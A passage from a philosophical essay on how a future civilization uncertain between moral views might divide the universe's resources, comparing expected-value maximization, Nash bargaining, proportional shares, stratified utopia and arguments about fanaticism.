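Proportional shares can be wasteful, however. If Jane is equally torn between wanting more people to exist and wanting fewer, she would give half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the donations would cancel out. On both views, mosquito nets would do some good. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore imagine that each view has a representative who owns a share of the resources proportional to Jane's credence in that view, and that the representatives can trade. Here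 they would agree to buy nets. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explored an earlier version of this approach under the name internal bargaining.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the Nash bargaining solution to predict what the representatives would agree on. It maximizes the product of the parties' gains over a disagreement point, which is the outcome if they reach no deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version raises each party's gain to the power of the credence in that party's view. Maximizing this product is equivalent to maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains.

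In the allocation model, suppose the disagreement point gives each view its worst score. If the substrate gets a share x, the gain is (W − 1)x on the substrate view and 0.999(1 − x) on the societies view. The civilization should maximize

p ln[(W − 1)x] + (1 − p) ln[0.999(1 − x)].

The factors W − 1 and 0.999 only add constants, so this is equivalent to maximizing

p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x).

The slope is p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is zero when x = p. The substrate's share therefore equals the credence in the substrate view. In the remote case this is a millionth of the universe, or about 10¹⁶ star systems.

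| | Remote case | Moderate case |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate's share | 0.0001% | 5% |
| Galaxies of substrate | 20,000 | 1 billion |
| Expected value, compared with a universe of substrate | 1.001 instead of 1,000 | 26 instead of 500 |
| Value if the societies view is correct, out of a possible 1 | 0.999999 | 0.95 |
| Value if the substrate view is correct | about 1,001 out of 1 billion | about 501 out of 10,000 |

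A maximizer of expected value would consider this division extremely wasteful, since it gives up 99.9% of the expected value in the remote case and about 95% in the moderate case. Someone who believes in flourishing societies loses only a millionth of the universe in the remote case, but a twentieth in the moderate case, which is a billion galaxies that this person considers almost entirely wasted.

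The substrate's weight has no effect on its share, so a theory with higher stakes doesn't get more influence. But Baker's objection to normalization applies here too. With a 5% credence, the substrate would get 5% of the universe whether it was 10,000 times as good as flourishing societies or only 1% better. For any of the lognormal distributions with a median weight of 1, it would get half, because half of the credence is on weights above 1. Dividing a view into many versions doesn't change its share, since their credences add up, but group prioritarianism gives the substrate a larger share if it counts as many groups.

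The result also depends on the disagreement point. If the civilization would build only flourishing societies without a deal, any substrate would be a loss according to the societies view, so that view's representative would refuse and the substrate would get nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this by making the proportional division itself the disagreement point. That secures the substrate's share, but it assumes that credence in a view entitles that view to resources, which someone who rejects proportional shares would dispute.

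Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that if both views value resources linearly, their bargaining solution makes the civilization indifferent between giving the substrate a millionth of the universe and giving it a one-in-a-million chance of getting everything. People who want to split their resources usually don't think a lottery would be just as good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

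A lottery might be unavoidable if the civilization had to use all its galaxies in the same way. In a preprint of their paper, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant suggest giving each representative a chance of deciding equal to the credence in their view. In the moderate case, the substrate would then have a 5% chance of getting the whole universe. One of the three finds such lotteries plausible, while another finds them "wildly unattractive" in a case where the losing option is to kill someone. As an alternative, they suggest letting the representatives bargain as if there would be a lottery and then choosing the option most likely to win, which would give everything to flourishing societies.

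Trade matters most in the suffering case. Without trade, a proportional division would leave one millionth of the universe empty and settle the rest, so nearly all the possible suffering would remain. But the representative of the view that the machinery suffers could trade this share for safer machinery elsewhere. If safer machinery reduced the societies' output by less than a millionth, both sides would gain from using it everywhere. If it reduced their output by 1%, the share would offset the loss from using it in at most a ten-thousandth of the universe.

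### When one side needs very little

Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise that could satisfy both sides almost completely. They compare giving all resources to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, would consider the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything.

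Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human perspective, the split could be more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds would make astronomical wealth possible. A 0.01% share of the affectable universe is about 2 million galaxies. If each side had an even chance of taking everything, each could expect only about half of what it wants. Both should therefore prefer the split, whatever they think of each other's values. Shulman and Bostrom also recommend including measures against the efficient production of misery, since many moral views would support them.

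This works only if humans have needs that a tiny share of the universe can nearly satisfy. But in our model, someone who holds the societies view cares as much about the last galaxy as the first. To this person, the 99.99% split would be worth only 0.0011, compared with 1 for a universe of flourishing societies.

Suppose instead that believers in flourishing societies would get half of what they want from one galaxy, two-thirds from two, and in general n/(n + 1) from n galaxies. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of bargaining, with each view's worst score as the disagreement point, the substrate would get about 99.3% of the universe in the remote case and 99.997% in the moderate case. In the remote case, the societies would keep about 140 million galaxies, which would give their believers almost everything they want. A view with a one-in-a-million credence would receive nearly all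 the galaxies because believers in flourishing societies would gain so little from having more.

If the representatives start with proportional shares, however, the societies' representative already owns 99.9999% of the universe and has no reason to give any of it away unless the substrate's representative offers something in return, such as resources close to home. Suppose half of what the believers want depends on how much of the Milky Way they control, and the other half depends on distant galaxies in the way just described. In the ordinary Nash solution, the substrate's representative trades its millionth of the Milky Way for distant galaxies and ends up with about 99.3% of them.

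A 2025 proposal called "stratified utopia" would make this kind of exchange the basic plan for space. People with ordinary values, who care about their families, traditions and familiar places, would get the resources near Earth, while distant galaxies would go to people whose values are sensitive to scale, such as those who want as much well-being as possible. The layers would become stranger farther from Earth, starting with a world like ours without extreme poverty, then virtual worlds, and finally optimized matter.

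Suppose one side values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, while the other values the nearby ones at 1 and the distant ones at 100. If they split each region equally, each side gets 50.5. If each instead takes the region it prefers, both get 100.

They find this exchange only if they bargain over both regions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, and consider any choice of how much to include in one bargain arbitrary. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant reply in a preprint that a bargain should cover whatever plans the decision-maker can settle on now. A civilization planning its whole future in space could therefore include every galaxy in one bargain.

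Separating people can't resolve every conflict. Someone who believes the substrate is suffering will object to it however far away it is, and two groups may both regard the same place on Earth as sacred. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if some groups create terrible things with their share, the future as a whole could be bad even if others use theirs well. It also suggests that groups might divide space roughly according to their power when settlement begins, which may have little to do with anyone's credence in their values.

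The parties would also have to keep their agreement, which Shulman and Bostrom consider harder than describing a good compromise because digital minds could come to vastly outnumber humans and outpace them. One possible safeguard is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. But designing minds to consent to a small privilege for humans may be wrong, much as many people would object to genetically engineering children to hold particular opinions.

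### Uncertainty about the decision rule

The civilization may also be unsure whether to maximize expected value, normalize or bargain. If it averages the scores these rules give each option, the original problem returns, as it did for a civilization unsure how risk-averse to be. If range normalization is the only alternative, a credence in maximizing expected value of just over 0.1% in the remote case, or about 0.2% in the moderate case, is enough to give the substrate everything.

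Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, makes a more general argument that people who are unsure about fanaticism should mostly act as fanatics. Suppose you have 50% credence that value is bounded, and can choose one of three options:

- A: 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- B: 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
- C: a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value if value is unbounded.

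B seems better than A because it offers a far larger amount with the same probability. If unbounded value implies fanaticism, C is better than B. By transitivity, C is then better than A, so the fanatical consideration determines the choice even though value may well be bounded. Bentham's Bulldog applies similar reasoning to views that ignore small probabilities, and argues that even a one in 10 billion credence in fanaticism would be enough for it to determine the choice. To avoid this conclusion, you would have to give up transitivity or deny that B is better than A.

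In a comment on the post, Michael O'Connor denied that value comes in units we can count, like apples, or that different theories measure it on a common scale. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument doesn't need a common unit, only one outcome on the unbounded view that is clearly better than a given outcome on the bounded view.

That assumption is weaker, but it still compares theories, and a defender of normalization can reject it. If the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes must count equally under both theories, 10 billion units could be a tiny fraction of what is possible on the unbounded view, while 50,000 could be nearly everything on the bounded one. A would then be better than B. The argument also relies on infinite or arbitrarily large prizes, so it doesn't by itself determine what to do about a weight of one billion.

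If the civilization normalized the decision rules themselves, it would follow the most likely one. It could instead divide its resources among the rules. With 10% credence in maximizing expected value and 90% in proportional shares, it would give the substrate about 10% of the universe in the remote case, instead of a millionth, and 14.5% in the moderate case, instead of 5%. But it could also be unsure whether to average, normalize or divide at this higher level, and the same uncertainty could recur at every level above.

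A civilization could stop the regress by accepting hard externalism and following the correct decision theory, but this doesn't help if it doesn't know which theory is correct. Baker also considers accepting fanaticism. The most urgent task would then be to compare theories with ever higher stakes, including infinite stakes, and Baker expects this to lead out of philosophy and into comparative religion and mysticism.
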